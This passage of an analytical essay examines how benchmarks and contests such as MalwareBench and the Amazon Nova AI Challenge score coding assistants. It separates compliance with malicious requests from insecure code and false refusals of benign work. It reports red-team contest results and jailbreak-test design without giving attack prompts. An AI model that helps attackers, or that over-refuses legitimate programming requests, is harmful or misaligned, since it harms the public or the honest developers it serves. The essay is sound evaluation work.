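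Small differences between scores near 100% can still matter, and an average can hide them. Qwen3-235B gave harmful help on 1.9% of attack requests, about six times as often as Sonnet 4, which did so on 0.3%. Qwen still has the higher average, 85.2% to Sonnet's 83.8%, because it scored 4.4 points higher on secure code.

Rescaling the two columns to have the same spread would give the attack requests more influence, but it would also magnify differences of one or two replies in 1,000. A harder refusal test would work better, though it doesn't make the average much more informative. On the conversations from Amazon's contest, safe replies ranged from 91.8% to 96.4%. Sonnet 4 gave harmful help most often of the five models but still had the second-best average, because its code was the most secure.

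### When "code security" means refusing malware

Some scores cover only one property but have a name that suggests the other. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced MalwareBench in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* and concluded that the "code security capabilities" of language models still pose significant challenges. MalwareBench contains no ordinary programming requests. It records whether a model refuses to write malware and grades any other reply from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (a full description with well-developed code that does what the attacker wanted). Better code therefore counts as a worse safety result, and no step in the grading checks the code for vulnerabilities.

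The overall MalwareBench score, which counts a refusal as 0, also mixes a model's willingness to help with its skill. CodeGen-Multi, an old model with 350 million parameters, averaged 0.57, while OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 0.82, which makes it look more dangerous. But o1-preview refused 77% of the time and CodeGen-Multi only 55%. Excluding refusals, the averages work out to about 3.6 for o1-preview and 1.3 for CodeGen-Multi, so CodeGen-Multi scored lower overall because it wrote worse malware.

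The label more often misleads in the other direction, as it does with RealSec-bench. Young and Moody's other examples include CodeSecEval, the source of the tasks in Tessa and colleagues' audit, and SecRepoBench, in which models complete code in existing projects. Neither shows whether a model would write ransomware on request. Even people looking for the distinction can easily miss it. Early drafts of Young and Moody's own review of refusal tests included SecureAgentBench, a set of 105 ordinary programming tasks, which they removed after reading the full paper.

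Mislabeling a problem can lead a company to choose the wrong fix. Suppose a company hears that its coding assistant has "poor code security" and orders more refusal training. The assistant gets 10,000 requests a month. Ten are malicious, and it helps with four of them. It also writes about 3,000 insecure programs for honest developers. If the training halves compliance with malicious requests and adds one percentage point of false refusals, the assistant will help two fewer attackers and turn away about 100 honest developers. The training might still be worthwhile, because two pieces of ransomware can do a great deal of damage, but about 2,970 of the insecure programs would remain.

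The opposite mistake is to buy a static analyser for an assistant that writes malware too readily. A competently written keylogger may contain no weakness for the analyser to find. If the system sends flawed code back to the model for repair, as AlquistCoder's does, the analyser could help make the attacker's keylogger more reliable.

### How the Amazon Nova AI Challenge combined them

The contest that PurpCode won deliberately used a composite score. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and reports the results of three tournaments. In each tournament, each of five attacking teams held 200 conversations with each of five defending systems, so every defender faced 1,000 conversations of up to five prompts.

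An attacker could win a conversation by getting the defender either to write vulnerable code or to comply with a malicious request. Amazon's CodeGuru first checked any Python code for vulnerabilities of at least medium severity. If it found none, three security experts read the conversation and decided by majority whether the defender had complied with a malicious request. They judged the intent of the request, so any code written in response to a malicious prompt counted as compliance, even if the code itself was harmless. The defence success rate was the share of conversations that the defender did not lose.

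A system that refused everything would have had a perfect success rate. To prevent this, the organisers also gave the defenders harmless tasks, including programming problems, questions about security, and innocent requests that followed malicious ones. They expressed each defender's results as a percentage of the original model's, capped at 100, and called the average "utility". The final score was

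score = average defence success rate × (utility / 100)⁴

These are the results of the first tournament:

| Rank | Conversations with vulnerable code | Conversations with malicious help | Defence success rate | Utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 21 | 90.1% | 100.0 | 90.10 |
| 2 | 156 | 92 | 75.1% | 91.91 | 53.58 |
| 3 | 302 | 194 | 50.3% | 100.0 | 50.30 |
| 4 | 112 | 17 | 87.1% | 74.66 | 27.06 |
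| 5 | 319 | 263 | 41.4% | 82.55 | 19.22 |

The fourth defender's score is 87.1 × 0.7466⁴ = 87.1 × 0.3107 = 27.06. It would have come second on success rate alone, but it finished behind a defender that lost almost four times as many conversations and kept all of its usefulness.

The fourth power makes the penalty severe. A defender with a utility of 90 loses about a third of its score, and one with a utility of 84 loses half. If the model that refused 40% of benign requests in the first example had a success rate of 70% and a utility of 60, it would score 9.1, far below the 65 of the model that answered everything. The rule is therefore very effective at keeping refusals from inflating the score.

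The formula may even penalize lost usefulness too heavily. Multiplying by utility only once would have given the fourth defender 65.0 points and third place. Some buyers, but not all, would prefer a system that is three-quarters as useful and fails a quarter as often. Sahai and colleagues tried several formulas before choosing this one to encourage teams to keep their models useful. That is a reasonable aim for a contest, but it isn't a guide to what a particular buyer needs.

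### What the Nova scores conceal

The utility penalty doesn't show which failure a defender is prone to. In the second tournament, the defenders ranked third and fourth had success rates of 64.7% and 64.1%, and final scores of 51.27 and 49.62. The third-ranked defender gave malicious help in 8 conversations, and the fourth-ranked defender did so in 54. Their results are nearly identical because the third-ranked defender wrote vulnerable code in 40 more conversations than the fourth.

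The order of the checks slightly distorts these counts. The experts read only the conversations in which CodeGuru had found nothing, so a conversation with both failures counts only as vulnerable code. The gap remains after correcting for this: the experts found malicious help in about 1.2% of the conversations they read from the third-ranked defender and 7.8% of those from the fourth.

Adding up the results of all five defenders shows how much a combined score can miss over time:

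| Tournament | Conversations with vulnerable code | Conversations with malicious help | Average defence success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 967 | 587 | 68.8% |
| Second | 1,378 | 237 | 67.3% |
| Third | 1,039 | 178 | 73.2% |

Between the first two tournaments, conversations with malicious help fell by 60% and those with vulnerable code rose by 43%, but the average success rate hardly moved. Part of the rise probably came from the attackers, who increasingly went after vulnerable code, so it doesn't prove that the defenders' coding got worse. Still, someone who followed only the average would miss both changes, which require very different responses from the teams.

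The score also counts every lost conversation equally. The most common flaw in the third tournament was a resource leak, in which a program fails to close something it has opened, such as a file. A defender that wrote a program with this flaw lost as much as a defender that gave detailed instructions for a cyberattack.

A third kind of event also affected the ranking. The organisers' table for the third tournament lists 119 "failures", apparently technical faults, for the defender that came third, and the success rates add up only if these count as losses. That defender wrote vulnerable code in 99 conversations, fewer than any other. If the failures were excluded, its success rate would have risen from 75% to about 85%, close to the winner's 85.4%.

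### Is there a good case for a composite?

A contest needs a winner, and scoring only one property would have let teams ignore the other. Under the Nova rules, every team had a reason to work on malicious requests, vulnerable code and usefulness together. This is a good argument for combining the results at the end, provided that the organisers also publish the separate results. They did, so outsiders can see the trends above. They also didn't choose the overall winner by formula alone. In the finals, eight expert judges tested the defenders by hand and then discussed the result.

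A contest could also set a limit for each type of failure and rank only the entrants that stay within both. Very secure code then couldn't make up for a readiness to write malware. The choice of limits would be somewhat arbitrary, but no more arbitrary than the choice of a fourth power.

Buyers have a different reason to want one number. A company that offers a coding assistant to the public has to worry about both failures and can choose only one model. But the right weights depend on who will use it. Consider two invented models:

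| Model | Malicious-request compliance | Insecure-code rate | Average of the two success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 79.0% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 77.5% |

If a bank gives the assistant only to its own engineers, very few requests will be malicious, and the bank should probably choose B despite its lower average. The choice is harder for a free public website. If 1,000 of every 100,000 requests are malicious, B helps 180 more attackers than A. But if both models answer the other 99,000 requests with code, B writes 14,850 fewer insecure programs. A is the better choice only if helping one attacker does more harm than about 82 insecure programs (14,850 ÷ 180).

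Reasonable people could disagree about whether it does, because many insecure programs never go online and many would-be attackers could get their malware elsewhere. To make an estimate and revise it, a buyer needs both rates, not just the averages.

Some developers also put both failures under one policy. Liu and colleagues' safety rules for PurpCode prohibit both insecure code and practical help with attacks, so a single rate of rule-breaking would be a natural way to check whether the model follows them. That could be enough for an auditor checking only whether a company keeps its promises, but engineers fixing the model would still need to know which rule it broke.

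### What laboratories report

Recent system cards are fairly informative about harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives the share of difficult conversations in which the model stayed within OpenAI's safety policies. It also plots this kind of safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests, and Astra improved on its predecessors in both. Plotting the two on separate axes is much better than averaging them, because a reader can see whether a model became safer by refusing more.

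These results don't measure how often the model complies with malware requests. The conversations cover many subjects, and OpenAI chose them because earlier models had handled them badly, so it warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. For a separate jailbreak test that includes cybersecurity, OpenAI reports how often the model refused to give unsafe assistance. OpenAI also trained Astra specifically to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably.

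Anthropic's September card has the clearest figures of this kind, with separate rates for malicious and legitimate requests in Claude Code. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a chapter-by-chapter commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), shows that the card for the next versions, released in November, again separates cyber capabilities from harmlessness.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, sorts safety-relevant behaviour into malicious use and loss of control. Insecure code doesn't fit easily under either heading, since the developer who asks for a login page means no harm and the model does roughly what it was told.

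The cards' "cyber" results are also easy to misread, because they measure skill at finding and exploiting flaws, not how willing a model is to help a criminal or how secure its own code is. OpenAI classes Astra at its Critical level of cybersecurity capability, which means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

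Independent tests suggest that this skill doesn't reliably carry over to writing secure code. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Astra was one of the models whose code became much less secure when similar code in the project was insecure. A developer who wants to know how often a model's ordinary code is vulnerable will learn more from tests like these, or from LSCBench, than from a cyber capability score.

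Access rules are another reason to score the two properties separately. Like the 5.1 versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations that apply and pass its checks. The two products could therefore differ greatly in their compliance with malicious requests, but they should write equally secure code when the safeguards let an ordinary request through. A composite score for "Claude 5.2" would then be wrong for at least one of them.

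### A minimum report of four numbers

An evaluator can avoid most of these errors by reporting four rates together: compliance with malicious requests, refusals of benign requests, insecure code among requests answered with code, and code that is both secure and working among all benign requests.

Any one of these measures can improve for the wrong reason. Refusing more requests lowers compliance but raises false refusals. Declining difficult tasks lowers both the insecure-code rate and the secure-and-working rate. Solving more tasks without taking more care over security raises the secure-and-working rate but leaves the insecure-code rate unchanged.

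The table applies the report to three invented models, each tested on 100 benign requests. The first two are from the start of this section, and the third is the one that refused 40 hard requests. The last column gives the score each would get if refusals counted as secure code.

| Model | Malicious-request compliance | False refusals | Insecure-code rate | Secure-and-working rate | Score with refusals as passes |
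|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 40% at random | 2% | 40% | 50% | 25% | 70% |
| Answers everything | 10% | 0% | 35% | 55% | 65% |
| Refuses hard requests | 2% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 88% |

The second model ranks lowest in the last column, although it gives honest developers the most secure, working code. The four rates also show that it helps attackers five times as often as the others do, which is its real drawback.

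Readers can check whether the reported rates are consistent with each other. If all the benign results come from the same requests, secure, working code can't be more common than secure code, so the secure-and-working rate is at most (1 − refusal rate) × (1 − insecure-code rate). For the first model, this limit is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, which is consistent with its secure-and-working rate of 25%. Evaluators should also measure false refusals on a second set of harmless requests that resemble attacks, but they shouldn't use that set's refusal rate in the formula.

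The report should state how hard the testers tried to get the model to comply, and whether the provider's safeguards were switched on, alongside the compliance rate. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of succeeding, the model would resist all 10 of 10 attempts 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), but all 50 of 50 only 36% of the time.

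Contest organizers or buyers can still combine the four rates into one score, using weights that suit their purpose, and anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them.
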